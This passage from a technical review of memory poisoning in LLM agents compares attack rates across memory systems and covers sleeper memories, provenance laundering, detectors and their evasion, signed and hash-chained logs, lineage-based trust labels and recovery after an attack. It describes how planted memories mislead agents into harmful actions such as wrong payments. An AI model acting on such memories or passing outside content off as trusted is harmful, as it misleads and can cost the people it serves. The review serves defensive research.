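| Graphiti | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Most of the difference comes from retrieval. A-MEM returns notes that keep much of the original text, and Memora can return whole past sessions. Mem0 saved some form of the hostile text in only 61% of runs because it often left the text out when extracting facts. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its searches return short statements about relations that can omit it.

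He and colleagues found that keeping the original text gave the best recall, but doing so also preserves hostile text more faithfully. Rewriting loses details, which removes some of the hostile text along with useful information.

When Yang and colleagues tuned the hostile text to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose for all five, reaching 44% for A-MEM, 46% for Letta and 9% for Graphiti. The text also spread as agents saved records of tasks in which they had used it, and these copies make it harder to remove. Even before tuning, about 40% of the A-MEM tasks that retrieved planted content received copies written after the first task.

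Yang and colleagues then gave each agent about 48 ordinary conversations to remember before its first task, and mixed the four kinds of work. The agents now acted on the planted content in between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. For Letta's agent, adding the conversations reduced the rate on mixed tasks from about 15% to zero. It also retrieved the planted content in only 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, because the ordinary memories competed with it for a place in the results. The 21% for A-MEM isn't comparable with these rates because it comes from runs with one kind of work.

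Even so, 45% of Memora's runs (56 of 124) included at least one harmful action, although only 5.3% of its later tasks (about 138 of 2,596) did. The rate per run is higher because the average run had about 21 later tasks, any of which could go wrong. The rate per run is more relevant for an agent that makes payments, where one wrong transfer is enough to cause serious harm.

### Memories that wait for the right question

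A planted memory can do nothing for weeks and then affect a request on the same subject. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. In one of their examples, a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink has no effect until the user goes shopping.

In a test of six models that could save memories with a tool, they saved between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the range was wider, from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4.

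Once a false memory was in the store, the system retrieved it in 90–98% of later sessions on a related subject and 3–18% of sessions on other subjects. A language model selected the memories in this system, so a vector search could give different rates. In related agent tasks, the models acted on a retrieved memory 60–89% of the time. Across all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

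Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to save false memories than at ignoring them later. It saved few of those meant to change its actions, but when given such memories in its context, it acted on 60% of them in related tasks. If several models share one store, a model that rarely saves false memories can still act on those saved by another. The same can happen when an operator restarts an agent on a new model and keeps the old store.

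### Cases in deployed products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. But they chose these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the figures show that real products are vulnerable, not how often an attack would succeed.

Dash and colleagues cite three reports by security researchers of similar problems in other products. Johann Rehberger reported one in Google's Gemini in 2025. In October of that year, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported one in Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described "AI recommendation poisoning", which means planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit.

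Rehberger and Unit 42 were testing for weaknesses, so their reports show what an attacker could do. Microsoft's report describes a commercial motive, which makes biased advice a more likely everyday result than theft. The papers that cite these reports use them as evidence that the attack is practical, and contain no counts of victims or losses.

The evidence of harm is clearer for attacks that deceive an agent without poisoning its memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) mentions hackers who took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into granting access.

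### Limiting what the agent may save

Access control is the main defence against direct changes to the database. The agent needs a key that can add ordinary memories but can't change permissions or the rules that always load. A program that only searches needs a read-only key. None of these studies measured how many attacks such limits would stop. Because the limits don't filter memories by content, they block few useful ones unless they separate users who benefit from sharing.

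Access control is less effective against hostile content that the agent itself saves, unless the rules also depend on where the content came from. A narrower rule about what to save can help. OpenClaw, which saves less freely than Hermes, stored hostile content about half as often. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the saving rule may not explain the whole gap.

Another option is to require approval for each new memory. Torres and colleagues tested this on an assistant that handles email and calendar invitations, using five memory systems and four models. With no defence, the agents saved about 98% of the planted memories, and the attacks later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

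Their defence, AM-Sentry, uses language models to decide what the agent may save. In its strictest form, one model scores each proposed memory on seven criteria, including whether its source is trustworthy, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it gives instructions. A fixed formula then rejects memories with low scores, and a second model looks for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this form admitted an average of 15% of the planted memories. The small Llama 3.1 8B had trouble with the detailed format and admitted 77%. Checking memories again at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

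The defence made capable models' answers only slightly less accurate. In the detailed results for A-MEM, their scores for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by no more than about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's score fell more because it also rejected many genuine memories. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence and wrote their text to get past it.

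A person can approve memories instead, as Gemini CLI's users do when the agent proposes an addition. This takes time, and people who see many harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. The request also has to be specific. In tests by Dash and colleagues, attacks that turned a user's ordinary "yes" into permission to save something got into memory 68% of the time in OpenClaw and 76% in Hermes. The program should show the exact text and its source, and ask about nothing else.

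### Screening text for attacks

Many developers already use detectors that look for hostile instructions in web pages and emails. Dash and colleagues tested four of these on memory attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% |

Hostile memories are rare, so even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can refuse more good memories than hostile ones. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 memories and 10 of them are hostile. At these rates, PromptArmor would catch about 7 hostile memories and refuse about 100 good ones, while CommandSans would catch about 5 and refuse about 4,500 good ones. Training CommandSans on memory attacks lowered its false-alarm rate to 8.7%, but it still caught only 61% of the attacks.

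The detectors mainly catch text that sounds like a command. PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit instructions, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. In the email tests by Torres and colleagues, it caught 85% of messages phrased as commands but only 6% of polite or descriptive ones.

A detector has even less to find in a plain false statement. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi develops. The experiment added three short, false conversations to the memory for each of 120 LongMemEval questions. These 360 additions made up about 1.2% of the memory, but they reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis's screening refused none of them. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions.

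Karunanidhi argues that a better detector wouldn't solve this. A false statement about how many playlists a user has looks just like a true one, and a detector would need to know the right number to tell them apart.

Screening can also remove useful memories about particular subjects. Two common detectors flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, compared with about 4% of ordinary text. An agent working for a security team could lose many of its notes this way. Aegis's full screening flagged 3.5% of the same sentences. While loading the benchmark's ordinary conversations, it refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they seemed to contain passwords.

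Combining several defences works better. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve defences on ten models. The table shows results for the undefended agents and four of the defences. Ordinary accuracy is the share of tasks the agents got right when nobody had attacked their memory.

| Defence | Attacks that changed behaviour | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 94.4% |
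| A consistency check before saving | 20.1% | 93.7% |
| A language model that judges each memory before saving | 17.8% | 93.8% |
| A combination of checks at saving and retrieval | 10.7% | 93.8% |
| A filter for text that a language model finds improbable | 58.6% | 61.3% |

The combined defence reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The last filter blocked so much useful material that the agents failed a third more of their ordinary tasks, and it barely affected the attacks. An adapted version did much better.

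The combined defence let through 3.9% of attacks that used one openly harmful memory, 11.6% of those that split the harmful content across several memories, and 14.2% of those that became harmful only in a certain situation. A check made when a memory is saved covers only that memory, so it can approve several harmless-looking entries that mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. In a distributed store, these entries may be on different shards and come together only when the store merges its search results, so the program needs a second check after the merge.

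Instructions to the model can also help, but not reliably. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to write a warning against saving memories from outside documents. With the warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false preferences and beliefs, down from 95.0%. When they adapted the attack to the warning, the share rose to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case, so a team can't assume a warning tested on one model will protect another.

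### Ranking memories by trust

Since screening can't recognise a plausible lie, some systems accept the memory but rank it lower if it came from an untrusted source. Aegis gives each memory a score that includes

w × similarity + v × trust

where w and v are weights. Trust is 0 for an untrusted source, such as a web page, and 0.7 for the user's own conversation. If everything else is equal, an untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

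0.7 × v / w

Aegis's default weights are w = 0.60 and v = 0.15, which makes this limit 0.175. The false memories in Karunanidhi's test used the wording of the questions, so their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine ones, well above the limit. Accuracy was 31.7% with the defence, hardly better than the 30.0% without it.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to w = 0.45 and v = 0.35, which raised the limit to 0.544. The next table shows the share of correct answers with these weights and with trust ignored.

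| What came from untrusted sources | Trust ignored | Trust weighted strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Only false memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories and many harmless conversations | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The correct answers, with no false memories | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The second row overstates the benefit. The harmless conversations contained no answers, so ranking them lower made the right memories easier to find. In the last row, the correct information came from untrusted sources, so the agent never saw it. It usually said it didn't know, which is better than a wrong answer but still makes the memory useless for those questions.

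Much of what an agent needs to know comes from outside sources. The news that Halden Freight now trades as HF Logistics would probably arrive in an email from the company. With trust weighted this strongly, the agent might never retrieve that email, and so might not connect the new name with the ban.

A language model can assign trust scores that are too low or too high. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues scored each proposed memory partly by having a model rate its safety and relevance. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 proposed memories, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 memories with the highest possible score, and 54 of them were hostile. Both are older models, but the results show why labeling a memory by its source is safer than relying on a model's assessment of it.

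Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories the agent can receive instead of lowering their scores. For example, a search that returns ten memories could include at most three from untrusted sources. An outside email could still reach the agent, but false memories couldn't fill the results. Nobody has tested this design, and one false memory among the three could still mislead the agent. The limit also depends on accurate labels. If the agent summarises a web page and the store records the summary as the agent's own work, the label is wrong. Signatures and records of lineage are meant to solve this problem.

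A plausible false memory can pass all of these checks, so an agent shouldn't rely on memory alone for an action that is hard to undo. If the agent remembers that a supplier has a new bank account, the payment tool should check the account number against the accounts system, or have a person confirm it with the supplier, before it sends any money.

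## Proving who wrote a memory and what it was derived from

An intruder in the database can change a memory's source label, such as "from an outside email". The agent can also lose the label by summarising the email and recording itself as the source. Cryptography can expose the intruder's change, but it is much less effective against the agent's mislabelling, because writing summaries is part of the agent's job.

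Few agents have protection against either. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security, and found that the work on the integrity of persistent memory was weak. Methods for signing software are mature, but research on agents rarely uses them.

### From a hash to a signed log

A cryptographic hash works like a checksum, except that nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. A program can use a hash of the entry "Never pay Halden Freight, supplier 4471" to detect any later change to it, if the hash is kept where an intruder can't replace it. But hashing each entry separately doesn't reveal a deletion, because a program that checks only the entries it finds won't detect that one is missing.

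A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If an intruder edits, deletes or moves an entry in the middle, every hash from that point on changes. Cutting off the newest entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, however, and someone who can rewrite the whole log can compute a new chain. Only a person or program that has kept the latest hash elsewhere will notice.

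A Merkle tree makes it cheaper to check a single entry. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, builds such a tree over the entries that each memory search returns, using

leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)  and  node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different first bytes prevent an attacker from passing off a node as an entry.

Small numbers show how a check works. Let the leaf hashes of four entries be 12, 40, 7 and 33, and replace the node formula with the remainder of 3 × left + 5 × right after division by 101. (Anyone could break this toy hash, unlike SHA-256.)

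| Part of the tree | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 5 × 40 = 236 | 34 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 7 + 5 × 33 = 186 | 85 |
| Root | 3 × 34 + 5 × 85 = 527 | 22 |

Suppose entry 3 is the ban on Halden Freight. To prove it is in the log, the store sends the entry with an inclusion proof of two hashes, 33 for entry 4 and 34 for the other pair. The agent hashes the entry to get 7, combines it with 33 to get 85, combines 34 with that to get 22, and compares 22 with a root it trusts. If an intruder had altered the entry so that its leaf hash became 8, the agent would get 88 and then 37. If the intruder had swapped entries 3 and 4, the root would be 65.

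Proving that one entry among a million is in the log takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. But a store that leaves the ban out of its search results can still supply valid proofs for everything it returns. Saidi's system signs a receipt of each search's results and their order, which could help an auditor discover the omission later.

A digital signature also shows who wrote an entry. The writer signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who has the database password but not the private key can't create a new entry with a valid signature.

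| Protection | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Old copy of the whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored beside each entry | Detected only if the intruder forgets to update the hash | Missed | Missed |
| Signature on each entry | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with the newest hash or root kept elsewhere | Detected | Detected | Detected |

The last column matters most for an agent that restarts. Suppose the manager bans Halden Freight on Tuesday, and an intruder then replaces the whole store with Monday's backup. Every hash and signature in the backup is valid because the data was genuine on Monday, so the restarted agent can't tell that the ban is gone. To detect this, a separate service has to keep the newest root and a count of the log's entries. If the service has recorded 5,210 entries and the store has only 5,190, the agent should not start work. In a distributed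 store, a replica that has merely fallen behind looks the same, so the program should try the other replicas before it raises an alarm.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank these protections on four levels. They wrote the scale for records of what agents do, but it suits memory too:

- Level 0: nothing reveals a change.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects each one.
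- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: outsiders can check entries or batches without relying on the system that produced them.

Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident. An ordinary vector store is at level 0, since any client with a write key can overwrite an entry. Agents need to edit their memories, so a team that wants a higher level has to keep a log of changes alongside the store. A store that signs every entry separately meets the definition of level 3 but doesn't reveal a deletion that a level 2 chain would. Signing the root of the log after each write makes such a deletion detectable, provided that somebody also keeps track of the newest root.

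### What the signature has to cover

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a memory layer that signs every entry. The signature covers the text, the writer, the time, a trust label and the entries from which the new one was derived, among other fields. It does not cover the embedding, and the record has no field for the version of the embedding model. A signature for a vector store should cover at least four things:

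- **The text.** Otherwise an intruder could change supplier 4471 to 4417.
- **The embedding.** An intruder could leave the ban's text alone and give it an embedding far from that of any invoice. The text would pass every check, but no search would return it.
- **The embedding model's version.** If someone labels an old embedding as the new model's, searches will compare numbers that have different meanings.
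- **The time.** An intruder could redate Monday's "refunds up to €100" to Wednesday, so that it seems to replace Tuesday's withdrawal.

The fields also need an unambiguous encoding. If a program just joins the digits, supplier 44 with a limit of 7100 and supplier 447 with a limit of 100 both become "447100", so one signature would be valid for both. MemLineage avoids this with a standard format that allows only one encoding of each record. Saidi also signs the name of the company that owns the memory, which prevents an intruder from copying a signed record into another company's store.

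Signed embeddings need new signatures whenever the embedding model changes. Ouyang and Hou measured 27.5 microseconds per signature, so a million new signatures would take about half a minute on one processor core. The job that computes new embeddings didn't write the memories, so it should have its own key and sign only the link between a text and its embedding. It should sign the embedding values as stored, after any rescaling to length one. These signatures don't protect the index, so a correctly signed entry can still be unreachable.

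Some memory systems also give each entry a weight that moves it up or down the search results, so an intruder could push the ban down the results by lowering its weight. In MutMem, weights run from 0.1 to 3.0 and change with how useful a memory has proved. Each change has a signature that covers the old weight, the new weight and the recorded reason, and the changes form a chain. When Saidi altered stored weights and signatures in a test database, the verifier detected every alteration. A signed change took about 5 milliseconds on one machine.

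Logs can disappear, and an intruder who controls a leaked copy of a memory can rewrite the fields that name its author. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide evidence of authorship in the memory's history. When an agent saves a fact, it often has several equally good options, such as which older note to link it to or how to phrase it. MemMark uses a secret key to choose among them in a way that preserves the model's preferences on average. The key's owner can later replay the choices and check whether they match the key.

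MemMark recovered all 40 bits of a hidden identifier from the final copy of the memory alone, while a wrong key matched only 15% of them. The verifier could also distinguish deleted entries, which left gaps in the record, from edited entries, which no longer matched their hashes. It recovered an average of 47% of the bits after the heaviest edits to the text. But the method relies on evidence stored with each entry, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested every way of removing that evidence while keeping the memory useful.

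### A valid signature on a false memory

Suppose an email arrives in July, apparently from Halden Freight, stating that the manager has settled the dispute. The agent summarises its inbox, saves "Halden Freight dispute settled, payments may resume" and signs the entry with its own key. The signature is valid because the agent did write that sentence, but the dispute is not settled. When the agent retrieves the entry in August, it contains no record of the email.

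Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this laundering because the rewriting makes outside content appear to come from a more trustworthy source. They had six models write memories from observations that included hostile content from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In at least 95.8% of the AgentDojo cases, the resulting memory presented outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something already confirmed. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the prompt asked for helpful memories but didn't ask the models to track sources. A better prompt might lower the rate, but the program would still rely on the model to report its sources accurately.

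### How MemLineage passes on distrust

MemLineage's answer is to record what each memory came from and let distrust follow those links:

1. Every entry has a trust label from 0 to 3, where higher is less safe: trusted (0), derived from trusted entries (1), derived from untrusted entries (2) or external (3).
2. When the agent writes a new entry, the program links it to the entries the agent has just retrieved. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how strongly the older entry influenced the new one.
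3. The new entry takes the worst label among its strongly linked sources.
4. The program signs the entry together with its label and links, so an intruder can't relabel it.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the labels of the memories behind it.

The rule in step 3 is

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

where c is the new entry, p is one of its sources, w is the weight of the link and τ is a threshold. Suppose the summary about Halden Freight came from the email (label 3, weight 0.9) and a note by the manager (label 0, weight 0.6). With τ at 0.3, both links count, and the summary gets the label 3. The agent can still mention the summary in an answer, but the gate won't accept it as grounds for a payment. The links have a further use after an attack, when a team needs to find everything derived from a bad entry.

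The simplest way to set the weights is to give every retrieved entry a weight of 1. This catches every recorded source, but it also passes on distrust from entries that had no influence on the new one. A second model can instead estimate how much each entry contributed. A third method reads the weights from the model's internal attention, but closed models don't provide access to it, and Ouyang and Hou have not tested this method.

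The gate can block an action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted memory and let the agent try again. It can also replace a suspicious value, such as a bank account number, with one from a trusted bill. Checking each value separately lets more legitimate actions through than blocking every action with untrusted text in its context. In a scripted comparison of 13 legitimate actions with trusted and untrusted material in the same context, a gate that checked the context as a whole allowed none. A gate that checked each value let nine complete and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

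### Why a higher threshold loses the trail

A high threshold sounds strict, but it makes the rule ignore more links. Ouyang and Hou show this with a judge that becomes less confident each time the agent rewrites its previous summary. The weight of link k is

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

so the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. This is the weight of that one link, not of the whole path, since the rule never multiplies weights together. The table follows an external email through five rewrites.

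| Rewrite | Weight of its link | Label with τ = 0.1 | Label with τ = 0.3 | Label with τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | External | External | External |
| 2 | 0.63 | External | External | External |
| 3 | 0.44 | External | External | Trusted |
| 4 | 0.31 | External | External | Trusted |
| 5 | 0.22 | External | Trusted | Trusted |

With τ at 0.3, the first four links pass on the email's label. The fifth is too weak, so the last summary has no strong source left and MemLineage labels it fully trusted. Every later memory based on it then starts with a clean label. A team that tested only one rewrite would conclude that a threshold of 0.5 was safe.

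Trusting entries by default when they lack strong links also helps an attacker who can hide a source. In Ouyang and Hou's own tests, the gate let a harmful action through when the agent failed to record the untrusted source, and again when that source's weight (0.2) was below τ (0.3). A stricter setting counts every link above zero and refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded source. It blocked the harmful actions, but it also blocked a legitimate instruction the user had stored directly. Xu and colleagues' design is cautious by default. It gives a claim in a summary no more authority than its least trusted source and treats missing information as unknown, the lowest level.

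### What the tests of MemLineage show

The main test covers three kinds of poisoned memory. In the first, the attacker's entries lack a valid key. In the second, hostile content reaches the store through a route the agent accepts, so the agent signs it with its own key. In the third, the agent summarises a hostile source and signs the summary.

| Defence | Entry without a valid key | Hostile entry signed by the agent | Agent's summary of a hostile source |
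|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and a Merkle log only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A script supplied the attacks and the agent's behaviour in this test, with no language model involved, so each result is a single yes or no and shows that the mechanism follows its rules. MemLineage also used the simplest method, which gives every link a weight of 1. The falling weights in the threshold example came from a script too, and nobody has measured how a real judge's scores change over five rewrites.

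In Ouyang and Hou's tests with live models, they ran GPT-5.3-Codex on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. It carried out the attacker's transfer in one pair without a defence and in none with MemLineage. When they set up the agent to trust instructions in tool output, it made the transfer in all six pairs, both without a defence and with signatures alone, but still in none with MemLineage. With MemLineage, the agent completed only two of the six original tasks, or four when the gate could insert trusted values. AgentDojo has no lasting memory, and the researchers supplied the labels for trusted bills, so these tasks test the gate more than the memory.

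A small live test did cover two sessions. GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. Without a defence, it sent an unwanted email in 5 of 20 trials; with MemLineage, it sent none. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem for a small store. Writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one took less than 0.1. But the time to produce an inclusion proof grew with the log, from 16 microseconds for 16 entries to 299 for 256. At that rate, a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second, unless the program stored the tree's inner hashes. The system also runs on a single machine. In a distributed store, the machines would have to agree on one root after each change, which Ouyang and Hou did not test.

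### The proof that rewriting can defeat lineage

Karunanidhi cites a proof that no defence based on a memory's content or lineage is sound if an attacker can launder the content. This result seems to rule out this whole approach. Louck (2026) gives the proof in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* and considers three ways to launder a memory. The agent can summarise hostile content in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it (as when an internal search tool returns a planted document), or the attacker can plant several entries that seem to confirm one another.

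Louck calls a defence D malleable if one of these transformations, t, can raise the authority of some memory x without a trusted party's consent:

D(t(x)) > D(x)

The proof has three parts. First, a defence that decides from a memory's content, or from a link that can be worked out from that content, is malleable and lets an untrusted memory cause a harmful action. Second, a system is unsafe if it doesn't record each memory's origin when the memory is written. Third, a defence is safe if it ties a memory's authority to that origin and raises the authority only when two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

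These results depend on several assumptions:

- The program that records origins identifies each channel correctly, whether it is the user, a verified tool, the agent or an outside source.
- The attacker can't forge these labels, break the cryptography or take over the channel through which the user approves actions.
- Sources that count as independent really are.
- The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations.

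The small model is enough to prove the negative result, which needs only one counterexample. The checking program found one that takes three steps: saving untrusted content, paraphrasing it, and acting on it. For the positive result, the program examined all 3,270 reachable states of the small model and found no violation, but extending this to a memory of any size relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

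The negative result is also narrower than the phrase "no defence based on lineage" suggests. Louck tested a MemLineage-style rule in which paraphrasing removes the link to the source and an entry with no link counts as trusted. MemLineage has this weakness when a second model judges the links, but not when every retrieved entry gets a weight of 1, because the links then come from the program's record of what the agent read and rewording can't remove them. MemLineage's guarantee holds only while every link stays above the threshold, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Louck's design needs a similar record, because it marks a note as untrusted if untrusted content went into it. Louck acknowledges a gap when the model assembles a value from several fragments in its context.

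Lineage has a more serious problem when a trusted tool repeats untrusted content, because the link then leads to a source the system trusts. Louck tested the lineage rule with and without the default of trusting missing links. Without that default, the rule stopped all the attacks that used summaries, but 74% of those that used a trusted tool still succeeded. It also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. Louck's design avoids the problem by treating a tool's output as untrusted if any of its input was. Across eight models, laundered memories caused harmful actions in 68% of cases without a defence, 47% with the lineage rule and none with Louck's design.

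One of Louck's tests used Mem0 with a Qdrant vector store, the closest of the tests to the systems many developers use. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials. With origin labels, none succeeded, and the agent could still carry out 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the labels. Mem0 rewrote the stored text, but the labels survived because a separate program kept them in its own record. This arrangement would suit a distributed store, where the labels shouldn't depend on which replica handles a query, but Louck did not test shards or replicas.

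Origin labels move the risk to the trusted sources. In a further test, one compromised source couldn't authorise an action, but attacks using two compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the accounts system and the bank would be a reasonable pair of sources, unlike two tools that read the same database. An action without two confirmations needs the user's approval, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

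A memory with a correct origin label can still be false, and Louck's design doesn't stop an agent from repeating it in ordinary answers. The design prevents the agent from paying Halden Freight on the basis of the false email, but the agent may still tell a colleague that the dispute is over.

Genuine instructions can also mislead an agent if some of them are missing. Suppose the manager writes "pay invoice 88" and, an hour later, "don't pay it". If the second message is lost, the first can still be traced to the manager, so the agent may pay the invoice. To prevent this, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) requires the program that authorises an action to see all the user's messages from the session, in order. The program refuses to act if a message is missing, repeated or out of place. The method covers a single session, and an agent that restarts would need the same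 guarantee for instructions given months earlier.

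## Finding damaged memories and restoring a clean state

A signature or lineage check can reveal that one memory is wrong. The operator then has to find out what caused the error, how far it has spread and how much of the agent's memory is still usable. The cause matters because copying the entry from another replica can repair damage from a disk fault, but if someone planted the memory, the replica would hold the same false entry.

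### Telling a storage fault from drift or an attack

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* identifies three points where errors arise: poisoning when the agent takes in content, drift when it consolidates, and conflicts when it retrieves. A retrieval error may involve no damage at all, so the operator should first fetch the entry by its identifier. If the text itself is wrong, other evidence can point to the cause:

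| Evidence | Storage fault | Drift | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum or signature | Fails if data changed; valid on an outdated copy | Valid | Valid if the agent saved the entry; an intruder's edit may fail |
| Replicas | Often differ | Agree | Usually agree |
| Original source | Correct | Correct, but the entry omits or exaggerates something | Contains the false claim, or doesn't exist |
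| History of the entry | Changes at a crash, failover or restore | Changes over one or more rewrites | The claim appears in a single write |
| Other affected entries | Unrelated subjects on one disk or shard | Rare details and conditions | One subject, often to somebody's advantage |

Different causes can leave the same evidence. If the withdrawn permission for refunds up to €100 reappears, a replica may have missed the withdrawal, a late retry may have overwritten it, a technician may have restored an old backup, or an intruder may have replaced the store. The permission's text and signature look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires records kept outside the store, such as a count of log entries and a list of restores.

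Damage can also have more than one cause. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker puts a payment instruction in a supplier's document and marks it as valid until June 30. The agent saves the payment details without the date, then pays an invoice into the wrong account in July. The missing date looks like drift, but adding it back would leave the attacker's instruction in memory.

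### From the first suspicion to the restart

1. Stop the agent and every job that changes its memory, including consolidation, retries and the deletion of old snapshots.
2. Copy the evidence to storage that the agent can't modify.
3. Date the first bad entry.
4. Find everything derived from it, including actions outside the store.
5. Repair a copy of the store.
6. Test a restarted agent on the repaired copy before restoring its permissions.

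If the agent has to keep answering questions during the repair, the operator can make the store read-only and withdraw the suspect entries. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withdraws a bad entry and every entry derived from it before repairing any of them. Without this step, repairs took about half as long, but every affected item stayed available to the agent in the meantime.

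The evidence should include each replica's entries, index and log, because a difference between replicas may be the only sign of a storage fault. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) cites an old security principle that a system unable to prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Many memory systems don't meet this standard. Orogat points out that updating an entry in place destroys the evidence of how it got its value.

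The bad entry someone notices may be a summary of an older one. The operator can trace its lineage back, then search the snapshots for the first one that contains the false claim, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. Five checks are enough for thirty nightly snapshots if the claim stayed in memory once it appeared. Each check should look for the claim in any wording, since the agent may have rephrased it.

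Following the links forward from the bad entry then identifies its descendants. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats them according to type. It revokes beliefs that depend on the bad entry, and quarantines summaries, user profiles, index entries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from other sources. It marks reversible actions for compensation and records irreversible ones as leaked. Marking an action only adds a log entry, so somebody still has to recover the money or correct the booking.

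A conclusion drawn from a damaged memory can still be right if it has other support. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, keep an affected conclusion if it also cites at least one unaffected source. This rule is lenient, since it would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget even if the unaffected source supports only the destination.

The final test can compare the repaired agent with a clean copy, as in an ordinary restart test. It should include differently worded tasks where the false claim would change the agent's response, as well as questions about undamaged memories on the same subject.

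### Three ways to repair one bad entry

In an invented example, an agent that pays invoices has nightly snapshots of its memory. Its first new entry on day 3 is the false statement that the manager has settled the dispute with Halden Freight. By the time an accountant discovers the error on day 10, the agent has saved 400 more entries. Twelve of them, including a payment plan and several supplier summaries, derive from the false one.

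**Full rollback** restores the snapshot from the night of day 2. It removes the false entry and its 12 descendants, but also the 388 good entries. It also undoes changes to older entries, so a permission that the manager withdrew on day 5 becomes valid again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring a whole snapshot doesn't require lineage for each entry. However, the operator must choose a snapshot taken before the false entry was written. If the operator believes the damage began on day 5 and restores the snapshot from the night of day 4, the false entry comes back with it.

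**Selective removal** deletes the false entry and its 12 descendants and keeps the other 388 entries. It may still delete some good information. If three of the 12 are summaries that also cover other suppliers, the agent has to rebuild those parts from the remaining sources.

**Replay** creates a new store from the night 2 snapshot, then has the agent reprocess the trusted messages, documents and tool results from days 3 to 10. This can recover the 388 good entries if their sources still exist, but the model may not extract the same facts twice. If it misses 2%, about 8 entries are lost. The replay has to leave out the agent's own earlier answers, which may contain the false claim, and it must not repeat any payments.

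| Repair | Good entries lost | False entries left | False entries left if lineage misses two descendants |
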